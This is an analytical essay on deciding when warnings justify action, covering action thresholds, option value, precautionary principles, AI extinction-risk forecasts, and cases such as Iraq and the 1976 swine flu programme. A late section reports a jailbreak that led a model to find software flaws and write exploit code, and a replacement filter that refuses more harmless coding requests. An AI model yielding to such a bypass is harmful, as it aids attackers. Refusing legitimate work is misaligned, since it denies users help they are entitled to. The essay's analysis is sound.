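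Early steps taken on a warning can also improve the evidence. Grabo thinks the Pearl Harbor disaster could have been avoided if the Navy had used all its available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese ships. She says that without an early general warning, intelligence collectors may not get orders to look harder, and commanders may then ignore or misread the last-minute signs.

Grabo also acknowledges that alerts have drawbacks. Mobilising large forces is expensive, disrupts the economy and frightens the public. An alert may deter an enemy who hasn't yet decided to attack, but it may also provoke him to strike first, or set off a series of responses that leads to a war neither side wanted. Intelligence analysts need to know about their own side's alerts, or they may mistake the enemy's defensive reaction for preparations to attack.

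Repeated alerts can also wear out the people who have to respond to them. Grabo writes that Hitler's postponements had this effect on the French and Dutch, who failed to alert their forces for the real attack in May 1940. She may overstate the failure, since Whaley lists an Allied alert for that date, but fatigue is still a risk. A government can reduce it by choosing early measures it can sustain for months.

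Even when governments prepare in steps, someone has to decide how much evidence each step requires, and a leader who wants proof can ask for it every time. Governments can settle this in advance with if-then commitments, which name the sign that will trigger each measure. A scale of alerts also assumes that the danger will grow slowly enough for people to move through the levels. Some decisions can't be divided into steps. Obama could keep watching the compound in Abbottabad, but at some point he had to decide whether to send in a team.

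## How probable must a danger be before acting is worth the cost?

Grabo argued that a 10 percent chance of attack might have been enough to make the US Navy disperse its fleet in 1941. Few presidents, though, would have sent a team after Osama bin Laden at those odds. Moving ships out of harbour is fairly cheap and could have saved many of them, whereas a raid risks soldiers' lives and a quarrel with Pakistan. Weather forecasters have a simple formula for this kind of comparison, which *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) traces to studies Murphy published in the 1960s and 1970s.

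### The action threshold

Let C be the cost of a measure, L the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts, and e the share of that loss the measure would prevent. If the danger has probability p, the measure prevents a loss of p × e × L on average. Acting is worth the cost when that is more than C, or in other words when

p > C / (e × L)

Acting is worth the cost when the probability of the danger is above a threshold, which equals the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent if the danger is real. Suppose a measure costs 2 and would cut a loss of 500 by 40 percent. It saves 200 if the danger is real, so the threshold is 2/200, or 1 percent. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent should take the measure, even though they think the danger is probably not real.

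The formula also gives the cost that a required level of certainty implies. A leader who won't act until 95 percent sure is behaving as if the measure cost 95 percent of what it would save. Postponing the Challenger launch would have cost far less than 95 percent of the value of a shuttle and seven lives.

If the measure in the example cut the loss by 0.3 percent, it would save only 1.5 even if the danger were certain. That is less than the measure costs, so no evidence of danger could justify it. People who asked in 2020 whether masks worked were asking a fair question about e. But e, like p, is an estimate, and a rough one may be enough.

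The office in the earlier example receives 100 warnings a year. Of these, 4 of the 10 strong warnings, 4 of the 30 middling ones and 2 of the 60 weak ones are real. In this example, acting on a warning costs 1 and prevents the whole loss. The table gives the office's total yearly cost, including both its precautions and the harm it fails to prevent.

| The office acts on | Each real danger costs 10 | Each real danger costs 50 |
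|---|---|---|
| No warnings, because none amounts to proof | 100 | 500 |
| Strong warnings only | 70 | 310 |
| Strong and middling warnings | 60 | 140 |
| Every warning | 100 | 100 |

If a real danger would cause a loss of 10, the threshold for acting is 10 percent. Moderate warnings are real 13 percent of the time and weak ones 3 percent, so the office should act on moderate warnings and ignore weak ones. If the loss would be 50, the threshold falls to 2 percent and the office should act on every warning, even though 90 out of 100 will be false.

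Acting on warnings of a rarer danger requires better evidence, if the costs and losses are the same. In Stephenson's model, acting on warnings beats never acting only if a warning is sufficiently more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. If a danger strikes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss, a warning has to be at least 3.2 times as likely on a dangerous day as on a harmless one. If the danger strikes on one day in 1,000, the warning has to be 111 times as likely. If the loss is also 100 times larger and protection costs the same, the required ratio falls to 1, so any warning better than a random guess is worth acting on.

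So far this section has considered average costs, but some losses are too large to average out over time. Stephenson compared two aims for a month of frost warnings. The best false alarm rate was 8 percent of harmless days for minimizing the average cost, and 23 percent for keeping the worst months from being ruinous. A government that fears a single disaster more than a steady series of small expenses can therefore reasonably accept more false alarms than the simple formula implies.

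### Waiting a year to find out

The formula compares only acting now with never acting. Often a leader can also wait, learn more and decide later, which is usually what people who ask for proof have in mind.

Suppose a danger has a probability of 10 percent and would cause a loss of 100. A measure that costs 8 would prevent the whole loss if someone took it now. The threshold is 8 percent, so acting is better than never acting. But in a year everyone will know whether the danger is real, and by then the measure will prevent only a share r of the loss. Someone who waits pays nothing in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth they pay 8 for the measure and still lose 100 × (1 − r). The expected cost of waiting is

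0.1 × (8 + 100 × (1 − r))

If the delayed measure keeps half its effect (r = 0.5), waiting costs 5.8 on average, less than the 8 for acting now. If it keeps only a fifth (r = 0.2), waiting costs 8.8, and acting now is better. The two options cost the same at r = 0.28. The probability, the loss and the cost of the measure are the same in every case, so whether to wait depends on how much of the measure's effect is lost through delay.

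The possibility of waiting also raises the threshold for acting immediately, sometimes by a lot.

| Share of the loss the measure still prevents after a year | Probability above which acting now is better than waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 28% | 10% |
| 20% | 9% |

In the top row, delay does no damage and the truth is sure to come out, so it is right to demand conclusive evidence before acting. In an epidemic that doubles every week, r falls quickly, and that demand is much harder to defend.

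The value of information is how much one expects a decision to improve by learning more first. Suppose a perfect test could show today whether the danger is real. The leader would then pay for the measure only in the one case in ten when it was, at an average cost of 0.8 instead of 8, so the test would be worth up to 7.2. Waiting a year gives the same information but loses some of the measure's effect. At r = 0.5 the expected loss is 5, which is less than the information is worth. At r = 0.2 it is 8, which is more. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a similar rule for business investment, that a firm should commit itself only when it expects to lose more by deferring than it would gain by learning.

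The example assumes that the year will settle the question. If it might not, waiting is worth less. At r = 0.5, a leader who still puts the danger at 10 percent after a year has no good choices left, because the measure now saves only 5 on average and costs 8. Waiting is then better than acting now only if the year has at least a 48 percent chance of settling the question. So people who ask for more evidence should be able to say who is collecting it and when it is likely to come.

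### When harm is irreversible, and when costs are

Economists developed the theory of waiting largely by studying environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to decide whether to develop land when nobody knows what it would be worth if left alone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the same problem using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both found that decision-makers approve too many irreversible projects when they use the usual method of replacing an uncertain future value with its average.

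This made-up case resembles one in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis. Clearing a forest now is worth 200, of which 80 comes in the first decade and 120 later. Leaving it is worth 20 in the first decade. After that, its value is equally likely to turn out to be 300, perhaps because it contains a useful plant, or 40, an average of 170. Leaving the forest for good is therefore worth 190, less than 200, so the usual method favours clearing it. But an owner who waits a decade can keep the forest if it proves to be worth 300, and otherwise clear it and gain 120. Waiting is worth 20 + ½ × 300 + ½ × 120, or 230.

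*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows why learning first can't make the later choice worse on average. Someone who chooses after learning the facts gets 300 or 120 here, an average of 210. Someone who has to choose beforehand picks the course with the better average, 170. The difference of 40 is the option value, the worth of keeping the choice open until more is known.

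Economists also use the term for the overall gain from waiting, which is only 30 here because the owner gives up some early income. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two measures relate.

Uncertainty about a danger can be a reason to wait, because money spent on protection may be impossible to recover. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of a power company that can't get its money back for pollution filters that prove unnecessary. This has to be weighed against the risk of irreversible damage, which is a reason to act early. In one of his numerical examples, society should adopt a policy once a pollutant has built up to 6.7 million tons, but the threshold rises to 16.2 million tons when he makes the future build-up four times as unpredictable. Greater uncertainty lengthens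 the wait because adopting the policy commits society to all of its cost, while waiting a little longer adds only a little pollution.

That result depends on assumptions that Pindyck admits may be extreme, especially that none of the policy's cost can be recovered. The damage in his models also builds up gradually. A danger that could arrive suddenly and completely is different, because waiting even one more month could make it too late to act.

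Measures that can be stopped avoid much of the problem. If a government can split the cost of the earlier measure, paying 4 now for a year's protection and the other 4 only if the danger turns out to be real, acting now costs 4.4 on average instead of 8. Waiting costs 5.8 at r = 0.5, so a leader who was right to wait when the whole cost was up front should now act.

Option value may not be large in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The chapter found few other estimates. When people disagree about whether to act on a warning, a rough idea of the size of the loss and the effect of delay will often be more useful than a precise calculation of what flexibility is worth.

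### Can anyone estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe?

A probability threshold for acting is useful only if we can at least roughly estimate how probable the danger is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a usable estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

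A car insurer can estimate the chance of an accident by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often larger ones should happen. For extinction by AI, we have no similar cases to count and no reliable theory to reason from. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published estimates of its probability are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

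Their main evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Participants spent several months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, was 0.38 percent. AI systems have improved greatly since then, but newer figures would have the same weakness if they were produced in the same way.

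Past records can't show whom to trust either, because a forecaster could exaggerate every remote danger and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under the squared-error score that Friedman used to test NATO officials, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

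They also argue, on political grounds, that a government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's estimate of 3 percent is a weak reason. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

The critics are largely right about the numbers, but their criticism supports less than they conclude from it. A decision-maker needs to know only whether the probability is above the threshold. In 2022, the median superforecaster and at least three-quarters of the AI experts gave estimates above 0.1 percent, and at least three-quarters of both groups gave estimates below 20 percent. Their disagreement therefore matters for measures with thresholds in between, such as the earlier example with a threshold of 1 percent. Averaging the estimates is a poor way to decide on those measures. Friedman and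 Zeckhauser's advice to act on the average would let the most alarmed people decide, since the average of 12 percent and 0.01 percent is about 6 percent.

One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They promise an argument for this in a later essay. They also list many reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the kind of people who take up forecasting. They deliberately set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, on the grounds that people calling for restrictions have to justify their figures. This choice about the burden of proof isn't evidence that the risk is low.

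Another reader's comment is more damaging to the forecasts. The threshold formula requires the probability of harm without the measure and the share of it that the measure would remove. The probability without the measure is clear for an asteroid, which will arrive whatever people do. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster who says "3 percent" may be assuming a lot of regulation or none, and an official can't tell which.

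In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, defends putting numbers on such events because it lets others track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They favour forecasts of AI milestones and of effects on jobs, which can be checked within a few years. Such forecasts would be most useful if a government had said beforehand what it would do when a milestone was reached.

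Option value also complicates one of their own examples, a restriction on releasing AI models openly. A government can lift a restriction later, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. That favours a temporary restriction if something will be learned in the meantime, though this benefit must be weighed against what users lose while they wait.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

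If L is large enough, C / (e × L) is almost zero, and almost any measure passes the test. Some people treat extinction as a nearly unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile, since the reward is infinite.

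An argument like this can also justify the opposite measure, because somebody can always imagine a way for that measure to save humanity. Halting AI might prevent an extinction, but it might also prevent an invention that would have stopped a plague. If the possible loss is unlimited either way, the decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can know that.

Even without counting anyone not yet born, a 0.38 percent chance that all eight billion people alive today will die amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. A measure that removed one hundredth of that risk would save about 300,000 lives on average. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even a 1 percent risk to billions of people would imply drastic policies, including a halt to AI development, so they demand a sound basis for the 1 percent. But a 1 percent risk doesn't justify a halt by itself, because a halt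 would also cost a great deal and might not work. The same risk would justify many cheaper measures if there were good reason to think they reduced the danger.

### Choosing without probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. But some cases fall in between, and Sunstein notes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that analysts may be able to say only that the risk of a catastrophe is between 1 and 10 percent. That range is enough to decide on any measure that would be worth taking at 1 percent, or not worth taking even at 10 percent.

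When people can't give even a range of probabilities, decision theorists have a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example with a loss of 100, the worst outcome is a loss of 8 from acting now, 58 from waiting if r = 0.5, and 100 from never acting, so the maximin choice is to act now. The choice would be the same if the measure cost 50 and the danger were one in a million, because maximin ignores probability.

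In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to leave people worse off. He makes an exception under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then lead to the same choice. He is more sympathetic in *Averting Catastrophe*, a book about disasters such as pandemics and climate change, where he argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too terrible to accept. Even then, it works only if the options have different worst cases, so it gives no answer if people fear that both halting AI and continuing could end in catastrophe.

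Another rule, associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome gets a weight of 5 percent, never acting counts as a loss of 5 in the example, which is better than the loss of 8 from acting. If the weight is 10 percent, never acting counts as a loss of 10, which is worse. The choice switches at 8 percent, the same as the action threshold. So a government that adopts this rule because it distrusts probabilities still has to choose a weight, which determines whether it acts just as a probability would.

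### Weak and strong precautionary principles

The precautionary principle, the best-known rule for acting without certainty, has very different versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, limits it to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, drops the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

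Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, takes over four versions from the legal scholar Richard Stewart:

- Uncertainty about a serious danger should not prevent regulation.
- Regulation should include a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- Those who run an activity that might do serious harm should have to use the best available technology, unless they show that it poses no appreciable risk.
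- Regulators should prohibit such an activity altogether, unless its supporters show the same.

Sunstein considers the weak versions a truism, though a useful one, because companies and voters do sometimes ask for certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly one in five Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until "we are sure" it was a problem. The Rio wording sets the threshold for action somewhere below 100 percent. It doesn't specify where, although "cost-effective" suggests a comparison much like the one in the formula.

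Sunstein thinks the strong versions of the precautionary principle are worse than useless. He defines a strong version as one that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates possible risks too. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and the smoke kills people. The principle then forbids nuclear power, the ban, and doing nothing, so it gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more sharply than missed benefits, and they worry more about new dangers than familiar ones.

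Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle is a way of shifting the burden of proof. On this reading, a company must show that a new chemical is safe before selling it. Such a rule doesn't paralyse anyone, since it applies only to the company's product and not to every possible course of action. The rule can still do harm if the product would have replaced something more dangerous, and regulators would need to allow for that. So Sunstein's objection remains a good one against the principle as a general guide to decisions, but is weaker against a rule for a particular kind of product.

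Shifting the burden of proof also changes who pays for information. A company that may sell a product until someone else proves it dangerous gains little by investigating, and the evidence may take years to appear. If the company has to show safety first, it has a reason to investigate quickly, and it is usually better placed than anyone else to do so. In the waiting example, that would raise the chance of settling the question during a year's delay.

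Sunstein also suggests making the weak principle more precise by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might support only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might support telling the public about the risk, and stronger evidence still might support regulation. The threshold formula gives a reason for such a scale, since research and disclosure usually cost less than a ban. But the response should also depend on the size of the possible loss.

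## What happens when governments act on evidence that proves wrong?

A government with a sensible threshold for action will still act on many false alarms, and some do far more damage than others. One led the US Congress to require a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in 1977, and another led to the Iraq War in 2003.

### Iraq

In a speech about Iraq in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002, President George W. Bush said that the United States could not wait for "the final proof", which "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". This resembles the argument for acting on limited evidence, but how much evidence is needed also depends on the harm and expense of the measure, and few measures cause more of either than an invasion.

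In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies gave Congress a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint assessment, which they had written in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

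A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. Much of its criticism was about analysts' doubts not reaching leaders. The commission found the president's daily briefings more alarmist than the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, and thought that their headlines and repetition made a few sources look like many. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball. Some intelligence officers doubted his honesty, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about their doubts before he presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003.

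The commission also found that analysts had come to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. The burden of proof had shifted, as it did on the call before the Challenger launch, but this time to those who doubted the danger. Iraq could hardly meet it, since having no weapons looks much the same as hiding them well. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but it had no authority to examine how policymakers used them.

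Waiting would probably have been informative. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, not years. The invasion began thirteen days later. Keeping an army in the Gulf through the summer would have been expensive, but an invasion would still have been possible in the autumn. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

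### The swine influenza programme of 1976

In February 1976 the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified an influenza virus normally found in pigs in samples from four army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died after refusing to go to hospital and joining an overnight hike. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, and almost nobody under 50 would have had antibodies to it. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report in *The Swine Flu Affair*, their study for the government, that by early March investigators knew of one death, 13 sick men and perhaps 500 recruits who had caught the virus, all in one camp. Investigators found no spread elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps or abroad.

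CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they didn't discuss these figures. Reuel Stallones, an adviser, later explained their logic with a four-cell table much like the earlier one of false alarms and misses. The only bad outcome was a pandemic without a vaccination programme. He counted a programme without a pandemic as public health, so his table showed no harm from a false alarm.

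CDC director David Sencer then recommended a $135 million programme to produce vaccine and inoculate the whole population, and President Gerald Ford announced it on 24 March. The stakes made some programme reasonable. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, put the economic cost of the 1968 pandemic at $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $135 million would have been justified at a pandemic probability of about 7 percent or higher, a threshold within the advisers' range.

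In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer's mistake was to combine the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to the public. Vaccine makers had to order eggs, in which they grow the virus, within about two weeks, but the decision to inject 200 million people had no such deadline. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had suggested making the vaccine and then waiting for more evidence, because he thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into so many bodies. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made mass inoculation depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

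Stockpiling had a serious drawback, because influenza can spread faster than health departments can distribute vaccine. In the 1957 pandemic, they had administered only about a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks began. According to one account that Hansen and Tickner cite, Sencer and a few advisers discussed stockpiling during a break and rejected it for this reason. Officials who had been sceptical of the programme later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had reappeared. That claim is easier to make in hindsight, and two months might have been too slow.

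Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. CDC suspended it on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. By then CDC had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The syndrome's rate was about one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people, and less than one in a million among others. The virus did not reappear anywhere that winter. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid another $83 million in compensation, after more than 4,100 lawsuits.

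If a pandemic like the one in 1957, which killed about 70,000 Americans, had arrived, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed this side effect. No pandemic came, so the people the vaccine made ill gained nothing from it, and stockpiling it would have spared them. Ford's decision to buy the vaccine still looks defensible, but starting injections in October, with no new cases anywhere, is harder to defend.

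### How many alarms are false?

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alarms and accepted only four as false, including the swine influenza programme. Their chapter, in a European Environment Agency report on early warnings, builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

Hansen and Tickner searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts to collect every case that somebody had called an unnecessary regulation. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had taken a regulatory measure and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the supposed danger wasn't real.

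| How they classified the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Real danger | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| Removing one danger would have created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The other three false alarms were the saccharin label, American regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation, and the government's decision to have farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that doesn't operate in humans. Hansen and Tickner argue that decision-makers could not have known this in 1977, and that the label was reasonable then.

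Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses. Their study does show that critics of regulation often call an alarm false when it isn't, as with acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. But it can't show how common false alarms are, because its cases came from a list of complaints, not from a list of all precautionary regulations or a random sample of them. The misses in the agency's earlier report were also hand-picked, so comparing the two sets doesn't give the ratio of false alarms to misses. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged to be either real risks or false alarms, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight. Some of another 32 cases they considered unsettled may also turn out to be false alarms.

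Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The study's list partly supports this objection, because it includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators class as generally safe, as a real danger. The tests for real dangers and false alarms are also uneven, because a case counts as a false alarm only if there is strong evidence of harmlessness. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

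Counting only cases where a government regulated also excludes some damaging alarms. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. The case counts as an "unregulated alarm", even though it is a clear example of people acting on a danger that wasn't real.

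### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block that ability. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

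The government published little evidence. Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said officials had described only verbally a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The next day, White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to expose the underlying model's full cyber capabilities, according to a Semafor report relayed in Knowledge Hub Media's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Shutdown*. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the partner was Amazon.

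Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the bypass provided no uplift over what people could already do with other tools.

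Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, but neither Anthropic nor the government had published an independent one when the controls ended. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered its safeguards extremely strong, which is relevant but doesn't show that they considered this particular bypass harmless.

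On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). In the passages reporters quoted, he didn't say whether the original evidence was correct.

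Users went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and the partners using Mythos 5 to protect important software lost it for at least two. Anthropic gave no financial figure in either statement. Some disruption continues, because the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

The warning about this bypass was probably a false alarm. The bypass existed, but the available evidence suggests that it did not unlock Mythos-level abilities, which was the danger Sacks described. The general concern was not a false alarm, since Anthropic considers Mythos 5 attractive to attackers and expects that someone will eventually find a much broader way past the safeguards. By Hansen and Tickner's criteria, the case would remain unsettled until independent researchers confirmed Anthropic's tests.

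Whether the government was wrong to act is a separate question. If officials thought on 12 June that anyone in the world could use Mythos-level abilities, a few days' delay might have let attackers do lasting damage. But the most useful check, testing whether other models had the capability in the report, was quick. Anthropic said that same evening it had already confirmed that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did. Commerce could have asked its own testing centre to run the comparison over the weekend, and asked Anthropic to block the technique in the meantime. The threat of an order would have kept pressure on the company to cooperate.

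Anthropic argued that recalling models over every narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry. That seems right if every model has such bypasses, as the company believes. But this is a reason to ask how much a bypass adds, not to ignore bypasses. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that uses that question as its first criterion, and has circulated a draft bill that would leave suspensions to a federal judge, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026).

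### Mistakes that governments can correct

The suspension ended after 18 days, and most of what users lost came back when access did. That makes it a fairly tolerable error, whatever one thinks of the evidence. The swine influenza programme was only partly reversible. Officials stopped the injections within eleven weeks because they were monitoring patients closely enough to notice a rare side effect, but they could not undo the injections already given. The invasion of Iraq could not be reversed.

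A reversible measure can still last a long time if nobody has to reconsider it. American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals that ate irradiated food. They didn't begin approving irradiation for other foods again until the 1980s, although it kills bacteria that cause food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner think stricter hygiene could have done the same job, so the loss may have been small, but they still recommend building re-evaluation into every such decision. After the 1976 swine flu programme, the US General Accounting Office similarly told health officials to set points for formally reviewing any decision based on very limited data.

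Setting a date to review a decision isn't enough if nobody has said what might change it. Sencer maintained that officials had reconsidered the swine influenza programme three times. But during the summer, a British team gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. An American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Neither result stopped the programme. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have begun by answering Alexander's question about what evidence would make them change course, and to what.

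Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to estimate the probability of a pandemic, because they thought doing so was unscientific. So in both March and July, Ford heard that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that this gave him no reason to change his mind. If his advisers had told him in March that the odds were perhaps one in ten, they could have told him in July that the odds had fallen.

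## Who gains from waiting for certainty?

The swine influenza officials did not give odds because of scientific scruples, but people who receive warnings can also have more selfish reasons for wanting better evidence. A politician may lose votes by taking precautions, and a company may lose sales, even when the country as a whole would gain.

### Avoiding blame

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. It attributes this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to actual or possible losses than to gains. In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood calls those who assign blame "blame makers" and those who receive it "blame takers", terms that Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) borrow.

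Weaver wrote that politicians who want to avoid blame keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to someone else, or switch to the popular side. Asking for proof can help with the first three, because it postpones the decision and hands the question to experts, who can take the blame if the danger turns out to be real.

Precautions usually impose a burden that voters notice, such as a new tax or a closed school. If the precautions work, nobody sees the disaster they prevented. If they work only partly, voters see both the burden and the remaining damage. A leader who waits loses nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, the leader can say that nobody had proof, and can share the blame with advisers who were unsure and other governments that also waited.

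In an earlier example, a measure cost 2 and would save 200 if the danger was real, so it was worth taking at any probability above 1 percent. Suppose voters blame a leader for the whole cost of acting but for only a tenth of the loss that waiting allows. The leader then weighs a cost of 2 against a possible loss of 20, and gains by acting only if the probability is above 10 percent. At a probability of 5 percent, acting benefits the country by 8 on average but leaves the leader worse off by 1. If asking for proof halves the leader's share of the blame for the loss, the threshold doubles to 20 percent. These shares are invented, but they show how a leader who understands the odds can still have reason to wait.

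Weaver (2013) argued in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* that negative messages about opponents had come to dominate American policymaking as well as election campaigns, and that this tends to lead to stalemate. Any costly precaution gives the other party something to attack.

### Do voters reward preparation?

Natural disasters provide the best-known test of this theory. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every US county. They separated disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and estimated how a county's vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending over the three years before an election. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings,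 disaster damage and the party's previous vote.

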